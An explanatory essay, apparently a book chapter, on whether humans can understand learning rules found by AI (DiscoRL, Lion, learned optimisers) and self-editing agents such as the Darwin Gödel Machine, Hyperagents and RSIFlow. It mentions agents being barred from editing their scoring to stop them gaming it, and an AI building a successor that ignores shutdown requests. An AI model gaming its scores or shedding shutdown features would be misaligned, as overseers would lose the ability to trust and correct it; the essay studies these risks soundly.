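OpenAI's manuscripts give answers to particular problems, while the third claim is about the procedure by which a system gets better at finding answers. It holds that changes to this procedure remain understandable to humans. Programs have now found several learning procedures, some of which compete with the best that people have designed, so we can examine how well people understand them.

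### How an outer loop changes a learning rule

In meta-learning, an inner loop learns using a rule, and an outer loop revises that rule according to how well the inner loop learned. The outer loop can try random changes and keep the ones that help, or it can calculate which way to change the rule, much as gradient descent does for ordinary weights.

In the earlier example with one weight, the slope was −6 before the first update and −4.8 after it. A slightly larger step size would have moved the weight further, by 6 for each unit of step size, and each unit of extra movement would have changed the loss by −4.8. The loss after the update therefore changes by 6 × (−4.8) = −28.8 per unit of step size, so a slightly larger step size would have reduced the loss more. Researchers call this rate a meta-gradient, and Chandra and colleagues' method multiplies the last two slopes together to calculate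 it.

If θ′ is what the system has learned after an update, and J(θ′) is the reward that it then earns, the outer loop changes the learning rule φ to

φ′ = φ + β · ∂J(θ′)/∂φ

where β is the outer loop's own step size. Here φ can be a single number or all the weights of a second network. The calculus is the same in both cases, but a person can read the result at a glance only in the first.

### A reinforcement-learning rule made of weights

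In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment such as a video game, and a rule changes the agent's network so that the agent earns more reward. People wrote the standard rules as equations. One of them, DQN, trains the agent to estimate how much reward will follow each action. If an action scores 1 point and the agent estimates that 10 more will follow from the next state, the rule discounts the 10 slightly, to 9.9, and sets a target of 10.9 for the action's estimate. Basing one estimate on a later one is called bootstrapping.

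*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) replaced such equations with a network. The resulting rule, DiscoRL, takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards these targets. AlphaGo Zero also learned from targets, but they came from game results and from a search that people had designed.

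People gave some of the agent's predictions a meaning in advance, such as expected reward. Another 600 numbers have no set meaning, so the outer loop can find any use for them that helps the agent learn.

The rule's network began with random weights, so at first it was useless for learning. Many agents then learned with it at once, each in its own environment. The outer loop measured how well they did and used the meta-gradient to adjust the rule's weights. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a smaller project that follows the same method, reports that each agent lasted between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it.

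Oh and colleagues produced two versions of the rule. Disco57 was learned from 57 Atari games and took about 34 billion steps to reach its best form. Disco103 was learned from 103 environments, including the Atari games and the ProcGen and DMLab-30 collections. Finding this version took 60 hours on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips. Its weights then stayed fixed, and DeepMind published them so that others could use it to train new agents.

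### How well the rule works on unfamiliar tasks

Oh and colleagues tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and tested both Disco57 and Disco103 on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. None of these benchmarks had been used to train the version tested on them. They say that DiscoRL beats or is competitive with the state of the art on several benchmarks, and that it improves with more numerous and varied training environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) describes the rule as matching or surpassing human-designed ones on Atari, ProcGen and Crafter, though Disco103 had trained on the first two.

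Independent tests on a much smaller scale had more mixed results. Gaspard used Disco103 and DQN to train five new agents each on six games, for 4 million steps per agent. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better. The last column gives the scores for a rule that Gaspard trained on sixteen artificial games, whose workings and rewards came from random neural networks.

| Game | DQN | Disco103 | GREMLIN |
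|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −82 | −97 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 188 | 94 | 47 |
| Breakout | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Space Invaders | 297 | 220 | 178 |
| Qbert | 409 | 874 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 389 | 441 | 189 |

DQN, which dates from 2015, beat Disco103 on four of the six games, including Acrobot and LunarLander, the only two that were not among Disco103's training games. But the test conditions put Disco103 at a disadvantage. Gaspard's agents had small networks, received lists of numbers instead of images, and trained for a fifth as long as the shortest-trained agents in Disco103's original training. In the final test, the DQN agents also always played the move they rated best, while the others picked moves at random according to their probabilities. The results are therefore weak evidence about Disco103 at full scale, but they show that it isn't better than human-designed rules everywhere.

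GREMLIN's outer loop clearly worked, since the trained rule beat its random starting version on all 26 games that Gaspard tried. The trained rule still lost to DQN on most of them. Training used about 616 GPU hours, so more training might close the gap, but Gaspard warns that the improvement could also level off below DQN's performance.

Researchers can also easily credit a learned rule with an advantage that comes from another part of the setup. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained agents on Catch, a simple game of catching a falling object, and reversed the controls halfway through. Agents using the learned rule Disco103 recovered much better than agents using DQN. But the DQN agents had a far larger store of past experience, all recorded under the original controls. When Luo gave them a store of matching size, they recovered slightly better than the Disco103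 agents.

### What people have worked out about it

Oh and colleagues studied what the 600 free numbers had come to represent. They found that the agent's new predictions contained information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its next actions. According to Luo, they also analysed how the rule uses bootstrapping, but these analyses covered Disco57 and did not explain how Disco103 uses its memory.

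This memory is a set of numbers that the rule carries from one update of the agent to the next. The rule's weights are fixed, but the memory can make it treat the same experience differently early and late in an agent's training. In one experiment on Catch, Luo multiplied all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change what the best play is. With its memory intact, Disco103 trained agents to play well for every constant from a thousandth to a thousand. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, it did so only for constants from one to a thousand. So the memory helps the rule work when rewards are very small.

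He then took memories from agents that had trained with rewards a thousand times larger than normal and gave them to new agents with rewards a thousand times smaller. On a scale where 1 is perfect play, the new agents scored 0.53 when the memory could keep changing and 0.02 when Luo restored the old memory after every update. Memories from agents with matching rewards gave about 0.9 either way. The rule can therefore use an old memory, but a memory that doesn't fit the new rewards has to be able to change.

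Luo and Li found a weakness in Disco103 by pairing agents that used it with partners that were also learning. In one short navigation task, the pair's score rose by 1.07 during training. But when they paired the trained agent with the partner's original, untrained version, the score was 0.12 lower than at the start. The gain had come from the partner's improvement, or from habits that worked only with the trained partner. Luo and Li attribute the weakness partly to the rule's updates, which ignore how a change in one agent will affect what the other learns next. With eight times as much training, Disco103 overtook the human-designed rule they compared it with.

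People therefore know what some of Disco103's predictions track, what its memory is useful for and where it is likely to fail. They might have guessed where it would fail without examining the network, because Oh and colleagues had trained it on agents working alone. But nobody has yet published an account of how its weights turn a stretch of experience into targets, so engineers can copy the whole rule much more easily than they can reuse one idea from it elsewhere.

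### Lion, a rule that fits on three lines

In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimiser, the part of a training program that uses slopes to change the weights. They wrote AdamW, a standard optimiser designed by people, as a short program and used simulated evolution to alter it. Each alteration added, deleted or changed one statement, using a list of 45 common mathematical functions. They tested the new programs on small training tasks and made further alterations to the better ones.

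By the end of a typical search, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. After Chen and colleagues removed these from their best program, twelve statements were left, and some still look odd. Three square a number, take the square root and divide the original number by the result, which is a roundabout way of finding whether the number is positive or negative. Another calculates a hyperbolic cosine and stores it in a variable that the program overwrites before using. Two more, which contain the constants 0.899 and 1.109, together keep a running average of past slopes, in which the old average counts for about 99.7% and the newest slope for 0.3%.

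Chen and colleagues simplified the program further and called the result Lion. If g is the current slope for a weight w and m is the running average of past slopes, one update is

u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)

w ← w − η(u + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here η is the step size, and λ sets a small pull towards zero. The sign function gives +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Suppose m is 2 and the newest slope is −6. Then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2, so u is +1 and w falls by η, apart from the small pull. The step would be the same size if the sum were 0.0012, because Lion uses the slopes only to decide the direction of each step.

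Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running record for each weight instead of two. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of one type of image classifier by up to 2% and cut the computing needed for one stage of training to as little as a fifth. On some large language datasets, the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant, and Lion's advantage shrank when each update used only a few examples. Google has used Lion in the system that predicts clicks on search adverts.

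People can copy Lion, but they can also predict some of its behavior and modify it. Chen and colleagues could tell from the sign function that Lion's updates would be larger overall than AdamW's, so it would need a smaller step size. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a review of the field, reports that the sudden jump in the sign function can stop some models from settling on a solution. To avoid this, other researchers made a version called RLion, which replaces the sign function with the arctangent, a smooth curve.

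It is less clear why steps of equal size work so well. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a later search that also arrived at updates that use the sign of the slope. The paper reasonably takes this as evidence that such updates are effective, but agreement between two searches doesn't explain why they work. The later search also switched off a correction that AdamW applies early in training and switched on a gradual increase in step size. The paper's explanation is that the two may do the same job.

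### Networks that act as optimisers

Before Lion, several groups had trained networks to act as optimisers. Such a learned optimiser takes in the slope for one weight and outputs a change to that weight. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained one on each of four small tasks. The largest task was training an image classifier with 82,250 weights to recognise handwritten digits. On every task, the learned optimiser beat three carefully tuned human-designed ones.

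To find out how the networks did it, they plotted each network's behaviour as a curve, which was possible because each network turns one number into another. One axis showed the slope and the other showed the change to the weight. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line. The learned optimisers' curves were also straight in the middle, but they flattened at the ends, so an unusually steep slope could not cause a huge change. Engineers already used this precaution, called gradient clipping.

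The curve also moved up or down depending on earlier slopes. To see why, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for a state in which the network's memory would stay put if the slope were zero. Near such a state, they could approximate the network by a set of separate equations of the form

v ← bv + ag

where b sets how long the effect of an old slope lasts and a sets how strongly a new one counts. This is the equation for momentum, a technique in which a weight keeps moving in the direction it has been going. One of the networks relied on a single equation of this kind. In some, b was exactly the value that the researchers had found best for ordinary momentum, and these networks performed no better than momentum did.

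They also found schedules for changing the step size and some new ways of adapting it. So people could read these networks in detail, and most of what they found was already familiar. But Chen and colleagues said in 2023 that optimisers like these struggled with models much larger than the ones they were trained on, so the networks that people had explained best were of little use for training large models.

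People can sometimes replace a learned network with a formula. In 2022 Chris Lu and colleagues let an outer loop learn one part of a reinforcement-learning rule, within a family of rules that people already understood. Their paper, *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, reports that they studied the result and derived a closed-form rule from it. It presents searching within this family as a compromise, because attempts to discover rules with less human structure had not yet beaten human-designed ones. DiscoRL later got good results from a freer search, but nobody has yet reduced the rule it found, Disco103, to a formula.

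### Learning inside a running network

Disco103 and the learned optimisers sit outside the network they train, whereas *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) describes a method that puts the learning procedure inside the network. The method, variable shared meta-learning (VSML), replaces each weight with a tiny network that has a memory. The tiny networks share weights but have separate memories, which change as data passes through. No outside program calculates slopes while the system learns a new task.

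Kirsch and Schmidhuber showed that such a system can carry out backpropagation, the standard method for calculating slopes in a network, just by running forwards. The outer loop also found new procedures that worked on datasets unlike the ones used to find them. Schmidhuber said only that these procedures "start to rival" backpropagation, in a plain-language account by KAUST, the Saudi university where he works. When the two examined the procedures, they found learning by "fast association", which they consider qualitatively different from gradient descent. This is a small piece of evidence for the third claim, because people could recognise and roughly describe a way of learning that they had not designed, though their description is much less detailed than the equations for the learned optimisers.

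Language models also learn while they run, without any change to their weights. Suppose a prompt contains the lines "3 gives 10", "5 gives 14" and "1 gives 6", and ends with "4 gives". A model may work out that the rule is to add 2 and then double, and answer 12. Here, reading the prompt is the inner loop and the model's original training is the outer loop. Engineers designed the outer loop, but nobody wrote the procedure the model uses to work out the rule from three examples.

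In his dissertation, *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) studied how this ability arises in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He found that training could take a model through distinct stages. It first memorised its training tasks, then could recognise which familiar task it faced, and finally could learn new tasks. The size of the model's working memory was crucial.

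A procedure of this type is harder to study than Disco103, whose weights are in a separate file. A language model's learning procedure is stored in the same weights as everything else the model knows.

### Code, weights and length

In the cases covered so far, the form of the result is a better predictor of whether people can follow a change than the level of the change is. The third claim implies instead that the level determines this.

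| What it does | Short code | Network weights |
|---|---|---|
| Solves problems | FunSearch's rule for packing bins | AlphaGo Zero's network |
| Changes how a system learns | Lion | Disco103 |

People can read and reuse both entries in the middle column but only partly understand those in the last. Chen and colleagues searched for programs partly because programs are easier to analyse and apply to new tasks than networks. Each statement in a program has its own meaning, and a reader can work through the statements in order to see where a result came from. A single weight in a large network usually has no meaning on its own.

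Length also affects whether people can understand a procedure. The 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples consists entirely of simple logical steps, but it is too long for anyone to read. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could explain their learned optimisers because the networks performed small tasks. A long program full of unexplained constants might be harder to understand than a small network.

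A learning procedure may be somewhat easier or harder to understand than a solution to a single problem. An optimiser applies the same function to every weight, so a person can sometimes draw the whole function on one graph, which nobody could do for a network that plays Go. But seeing the effects of a learning rule takes a whole training run, while a player can test a strange move in one game.

Even when a rule consists of weights, its designers can guarantee some of its properties. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes a rule for games with two possible actions. The program applies the rule twice, the second time with the names of the actions swapped, and averages the results. Because of this averaging, people can know without reading the weights that the update cannot depend on what the actions are called.

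Kirsch suggests that engineers who insist on readable rules may give up some performance. Methods with more built-in structure can draw on what people already know about learning, but freer ones may find more expressive procedures. It is unclear how much performance would be lost. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, report a severe lack of comparison between the different approaches before their own study. Comparing Lion with Disco103 can't settle the question, because they do different jobs.

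### What is left of the third claim

Disco103 is the closest thing so far to a counterexample to the third claim, but it isn't clearly better than human-made rules or clearly beyond explanation. It did very well on its makers' benchmarks and less well in small independent tests. People explained parts of it within about a year, and more study would probably explain more.

The claim is still hard to defend if it means that people can count on understanding such changes, because engineers can now train agents with Disco103, a rule that nobody fully understands. Disco103 still trains its agents by gradient descent and is at most somewhat better than its rivals, so it doesn't refute Wang, Liu and Dougherty's doubt that a drastically better way of learning exists. But it shows that a learning procedure can be hard to understand without being drastically better, which their argument doesn't allow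 for.

A defender can reply that people still designed and understood the outer loop. Oh and colleagues chose the environments, the form of the rule's network, the measure of success and the formula for the meta-gradient. They also made the process deterministic, so anyone with the same code and hardware could repeat it exactly. In the earlier notation, M is fixed and people can write it down, even if they can't read the φ it produces.

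This reply is correct, and such knowledge has practical uses. Researchers who know that Disco103 learned from agents working alone have a reason to test it with partners. Its weights are fixed, so they can also keep testing the same rule for as long as they like.

But people have this type of understanding of AlphaGo Zero. They know the formula that trained it, and this does not tell them why it makes a particular move. If knowing the outer loop is enough to make a learning procedure comprehensible, then knowing gradient descent is enough to make every move comprehensible, and the second claim would be false. Keeping both claims requires a standard of understanding that Disco103 meets and AlphaGo Zero's play does not, and so far the two look much alike.

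The reply also depends on people continuing to write the outer loop, but one aim of Kirsch's dissertation is AI that improves itself with as little human engineering as possible.

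## Systems that edit their own means of improvement

Oh and colleagues ran the outer loop that produced Disco103 and then froze the result. A system that kept revising its own means of improvement would differ because each gain could make the next one easier. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that such a system would break a pattern that has held since life began.

### The protected level

Yudkowsky's argument starts with evolution. Genes mutate, recombine and reproduce, and this fairly simple process made cats, which are far more complicated than it is. The genes hardly ever changed the process itself. Sex was an exception, because it changed how natural selection combines genes. He also counts cells and DNA as exceptions. Biologists organise the history of life around these few events, but he thinks a good programmer would have ideas of that quality within ten minutes.

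He sees the same pattern in culture. Scientists build on earlier science, but their brains have barely changed since the first farmers. Writing and the experimental method help people think better without altering the brain's underlying design. In both cases, improvements accumulated, but the level that did the optimising was protected from change. An AI that understood and rewrote its whole design would have no such protected level. Its processor would stay the same, at least at first, but a processor does none of the optimising.

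Yudkowsky accepted that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own code, just as a chimpanzee would gain nothing from being able to rewrite its brain. He also accepted that he was reasoning by analogy. The argument shows that gains could feed back into the means of improvement, but not how strong that feedback would be.

Whether the gains from self-editing level off or accelerate depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose the first round adds 10 points to a score that has no ceiling, and each later round adds k times as much as the one before. If k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never passes 20. If k is 1.1, the total reaches about 573 after 20 rounds, and each round still adds more than the last.

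The economist Robin Hanson called this view "meta-level determinism", because in it, changes at the meta level determine how fast everything else grows. He doubted that history supports it. Human economic growth has sped up enormously twice, and neither speedup required a change in the human brain. By Hanson's estimates, the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years while people lived by foraging, every thousand years or so once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era.

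Yudkowsky could reply that writing and science count as small changes to the meta level. He would then need a way to tell in advance which inventions count, or his theory could explain any history. But Hanson's record has very few jumps, so it is a weak guide to the next one. Hanson's objection also concerns the speed of growth, but a system could redesign itself slowly and still end up with a way of learning that nobody understands.

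### A proof before every change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the change is worth making. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher uses axioms that describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, what is known about the environment, and the program's own code.

The searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, each paired with an attempted proof. The proof must show that making the rewrite now would bring more expected reward over the rest of the machine's life than leaving the program as it is. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too.

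An unchanged program can still search for a better rewrite. The proof therefore has to show that rewriting now is better than waiting, which is why Schmidhuber can call each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

Some changes might be provable in this way. If a routine will run a million more times, a new version saves a millisecond each time, and the switch takes ten seconds, the machine comes out 990 seconds ahead. Most useful changes to an AI system aren't like this. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding a test-running tool to a coding agent. The tool might help, or it might confuse the agent on projects with a different set-up, depending on how the underlying model was trained. They say that without restrictive assumptions, nobody can prove in practice whether such a change is beneficial.

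Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, including some that cannot be proved from its axioms. He adds that people couldn't do much in such cases either. That seems hasty, because engineers regularly adopt changes without a proof when they work in tests, as Google did with Lion.

A working Gödel machine would have been unusually easy to check, since every change would come with a proof that an ordinary program could verify. It might still have been hard to explain, just as the proof about Pythagorean triples is hard to explain even though a program can check it.

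### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) also edits itself, but it tests each change instead of requiring a proof that the change helps. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen language model and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round goes as follows.

1. The DGM picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score makes an agent more likely to be picked, and having many children already makes it less likely, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
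2. A prompt written by people gives a language model the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent attempted, including hidden tests that the parent never saw. The prompt asks for one improvement that would help on tasks in general, written up as a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carries out the request by editing its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
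5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

Zhang and Hu's team ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes the agents made to themselves included better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs and a step for reviewing their own work.

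Two control experiments help explain the gains. In one, the first agent did all the editing, even as its descendants improved. In the other, each agent built on the one just before it, without an archive. The DGM outperformed both. Its advantage over the first control is more relevant to recursive improvement, because it suggests that the improved agents were also better at making further improvements.

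Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a plain-language account by one of the organisations behind the project, concludes from better coding scores alone that the system has become better at improving itself. This is partly plausible because editing one's own code is a coding task. But making an edit is a different skill from working out what to edit, and the fixed prompt in the second step did much of the working out. A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, does not assume that an agent's own score is the best guide. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search by measuring how productive all of an agent's descendants are as a group.

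The benchmark the DGM used, SWE-bench Verified, also has problems, even though people had filtered it to remove unsolvable tasks. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the hard problems it examined had tests that reject correct answers. Memorised answers make the scores less meaningful, but they can't alone explain the rise from 20% to 50%, because the first and last agents in the SWE-bench run used the same frozen model.

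### Making the editor editable

An agent that gets better at a task other than programming may not get better at editing itself. Learning to write better poems, for example, would not improve its ability to change its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove this dependence on programming in a system they first described in March 2026 (*Hyperagents*). Jenny Zhang also led the work on the DGM.

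A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the program, including itself. The first version of the meta agent receives little more than the location of the code and past results, the number of rounds left, and a one-line instruction to modify anything.

The system keeps an archive, as the DGM does, and picks parents with a fixed formula. If a is an agent's score, m the average of the three best scores so far and n the number of its working children, the agent's weight is

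w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − m))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of being the next parent is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which have 4, 1 and 0 children. Their chances are 22%, 38% and 40%, so the lowest-scoring agent is the most likely parent. This weighting gives a low-scoring agent with one useful feature some chance to pass it on. Many of the best hyperagents had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents.

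On Polyglot, the hyperagents did about as well as the DGM, although nobody had designed them for coding. Their score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%. In two tasks less like programming, agents predicted whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected a paper, and wrote the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. For the robot task, they practised on rewards for walking forward and were then tested on rewards for raising its body as high as possible.

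The table gives the median test score over five runs of 100 rounds.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any editing | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent doing all the editing | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| DGM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DGM with its prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |

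The first agent's score of zero makes the improvement in paper review look larger than it was. The agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was also not statistically significant. The experiment does show that an editable meta agent could match the work of people who adapted the older system by hand.

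### Whether the editor got better

A high score could come entirely from improvements to the task agent, so it doesn't prove that the meta agent improved. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the meta agents on a new task, grading solutions to math olympiad problems. They took hyperagents from the paper-review and robot runs, froze the meta agents so they couldn't improve any further, and gave each one 50 rounds to produce a good grader.

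The original meta agent scored 0.00 on this test, as did agents from the hand-adapted DGM. The meta agents from the hyperagent runs reached 0.63. To find out which half of the program was responsible, the team transferred the halves separately. The experienced meta agent with a fresh task agent reached 0.62, while the experienced task agent with the original meta agent reached 0.10.

In their paper on robots, Zhou and colleagues proposed a matched comparison in which an old and a new improvement procedure start from the same system. This test comes close, but it used only one new type of task and matched the number of rounds, not the amount of computing. An evolved agent could call the language model more often within a round, so part of its advantage may have come from using more computing. The format problem matters here too, since the starting score of zero again came from answers in the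 wrong form.

The advantage also shrank in longer runs. After editing themselves for 200 rounds, meta agents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. ProofAutoGrader, a grader designed by people, scored 0.67. A hyperagent that began with ProofAutoGrader's code raised the score to 0.70 and accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The new grader recognised more partly correct solutions but was slightly worse at recognising fully correct ones.

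Zhang and colleagues say that improvement levelled off within a few hundred rounds and that their results do not establish self-accelerating progress. They suggest that the fixed set of tasks may have caused the levelling off. If so, more varied tasks could prolong the gains. In these experiments, k from the earlier calculation was apparently below 1.

### What the agents wrote

The hyperagents' edits to their own meta agents are mostly ordinary good practice. Later versions began reading the results of previous rounds before making changes, and some added a program that recorded every score and compared the average of the last five with the average of the five before. One version attempted major redesigns when more than five rounds were left and restricted itself to safe repairs when there were two or fewer.

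Another version checked whether its answers had become lopsided. In one case, the check flagged the paper reviewer, which was accepting 99% of papers and getting 49% of its decisions right. After a correction, its accuracy rose to 63%.

Some agents kept written notes. One recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that generation 66 had become far too lenient. It attributed the leniency to phrases in the instructions such as "critical yet fair" and replaced them with explicit grounds for rejection. Another agent concluded that language models respond better to a set procedure than to instructions about attitude.

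Anyone can read these changes, and Zhang and colleagues have released the logs for auditing. The changes are much easier to inspect than the learned update rules. A reader can predict much of what a new piece of code will do and reuse it in another project.

It is harder to say why an edit worked. The note about lenient phrases is a guess, and the agent changed several other things when it acted on it. The notes can also be wrong. In one, generation 64 accepted 53% of papers, while in another it rejected 53%. Only the first figure fits the other numbers in the notes, so a careful reader can find the mistake, but that takes time and the agent worked fast. According to its own timestamps, it wrote up its next set of changes less than three minutes after recording generation 66's failure.

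In a separate experiment, the team let hyperagents rewrite the rule for picking parents, which initially chose at random. In every run they produced versions of a method published in 2002, which adds a bonus to the score of options tried less often than others. The rewritten rules averaged 0.49 across the two tasks, compared with 0.43 for random choice and 0.53 for the formula that people had written, but none of these differences was statistically significant. So when these agents redesigned part of their own search, experts could recognise the result immediately, and it was no better than what people already had.

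### RSIFlow and a mixture of text and weights

The DGM and the hyperagents never changed the weights of a language model. RSIFlow does. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RSIFlow*, describe a system in which a large model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acts as the meta agent for a much smaller one, Qwen3, with 4 or 8 billion weights. (The first author is Huan Zhang, not Jenny Zhang.)

In each of five rounds, the small model attempts 600 practice tasks in programming, tool use and answering questions by search. The meta agent studies the failures, then either trains the small model on the model's own successful attempts, rewrites the program around the model, or gives the model advice on revising its answers. It can try up to two changes per round, and the first that raises the score on those tasks is kept. The meta agent then records what it learned as a "skill" to guide its later choices, noting when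 the skill applies and the evidence for and against it.

In one run, the meta agent added a check in the first round that answers were in the right form, and a check in the second that an action had succeeded before the model claimed to have finished. It trained the small model in the third and fourth rounds, and in the fifth it helped the model revise its answers. The average score over six benchmarks rose from 32.2% after the first round to 51.2% after the last. The unmodified model averages 37.5% in another of the paper's experiments, so the gain over that baseline is closer to 14 points than 19. Part of the final rise came from letting the model revise each test answer once, using error messages but not the correct answers.

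Two comparisons provide evidence that the meta agent improved. Without the accumulated skills, the average score was 45.5% instead of 51.2%. The team also gave five successive versions of the meta agent the same untrained model to improve. The first and fifth versions both chose to rewrite the surrounding program, but the first raised the programming score only from 48.25% to 48.30%, while the fifth raised it to 68.86%. The versions didn't improve steadily, and the second did slightly worse on average than the first.

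How much RSIFlow improved also depended heavily on the meta agent's language model, which the system could never edit. On one programming benchmark, RSIFlow gained 24.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.6 with Claude Sonnet 5 and 4.9 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### The level that is still protected

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | Whether people could read the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
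| DGM | The agent's own code | Model weights, the prompt that proposes edits, the selection rule, the benchmarks | Yes |
| Hyperagents | The agent's own code, including the part that edits it | Model weights, the tasks and scoring, the number of rounds and, in the main experiments, the selection rule | Yes |
| RSIFlow | The small model's weights, its surrounding program and its answers; the meta agent's skills and procedures | The meta agent's weights, the acceptance rule, the tasks, the number of rounds and attempts | The text and code, but not the weights |

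*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents as "fully open-ended", which overstates the evidence. Zhang and Zhao's team, who built Hyperagents, list its fixed parts and say that every working system has a fixed boundary. They did not let the agents edit the scoring, partly to stop them from gaming it.

The frozen language model is the most important entry in the table because it proposes every edit. In Yudkowsky's terms, it is a protected level that does most of the optimising. The agents improve their notes, tools and habits while the model stays the same, much as people invented writing and science while the human brain stayed the same. These systems therefore resemble human culture more than they resemble the AI Yudkowsky had in mind, and they probably don't reach the top level of Yampolskiy's classification.

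The systems' changes are also easy to read because the experiments mostly left the language model's unreadable weights alone and let the systems edit code and text. The results support the claim that people can understand changes to how a system learns, but only for systems built this way. Zhang and Hu's team expect that later versions could rewrite the scripts that train a new language model, which they left out because of the cost. People could still read those scripts but not the resulting weights, and the new model would propose the next script.

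### Inside the laboratories

AI companies can afford to train new models, and some of their systems already help train them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues described in 2025, extends the method of FunSearch from short functions to whole programs. Zhang and colleagues class it as improving programs rather than its own improvement procedure. But one program it improved helps train Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

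AlphaEvolve found a better way to break up the large matrix multiplications in Gemini's training, which made them 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The overall saving is smaller because these multiplications take up only about a twentieth of the training time. Novikov and colleagues called gains of this type moderate and said that the feedback loop takes months. If every round saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at three months a round. The changes are in code, so engineers can read them.

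In September 2026, Anthropic published broader figures, reporting that its model Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so an outside check could produce quite different numbers, but the rise is large enough that some of it is probably real.

Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work. If that work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Supervision takes time too, and some experiments have to run for days no matter who designed them. But Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

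Neither figure measures whether staff understand the changes they approve. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. An engineer can approve such code after checking that it passes its tests and looks sensible, but may still be unable to explain why a new training method beats the old one.

This problem is older than AI-written code, since engineers used Lion before anyone could fully explain it. A fair test would therefore compare how well reviewers can explain Claude's changes with how well they can explain their colleagues', and repeat the comparison as Claude's share of the changes grows. No laboratory appears to have published such a test, so outsiders can't tell whether understanding is keeping up.

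## Whether a fixed and understood learning procedure makes AI safer

If people might not understand the changes AI makes to how AI learns, one option is to avoid such changes. Yudkowsky describes this option in Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* (KANSI). A KANSI design is a powerful AI that runs on algorithms people understand and does not extensively modify itself.

### What the design forbids and what it would simplify

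A KANSI system would get its power from scale. Yudkowsky imagines a team that runs something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computing cluster until the system can work out how proteins fold and can build nanotechnology. The team continuously monitors the system's processes and the problems it works on, and never lets it improve itself. In the earlier notation, θ may change freely but φ stays as people wrote it.

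He expects this to simplify several problems in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. One is reflective stability, which is whether a system keeps its safety features when it redesigns itself. An AI that always shuts down on request might build a successor that doesn't, because nothing in its goals required it to pass the feature on.

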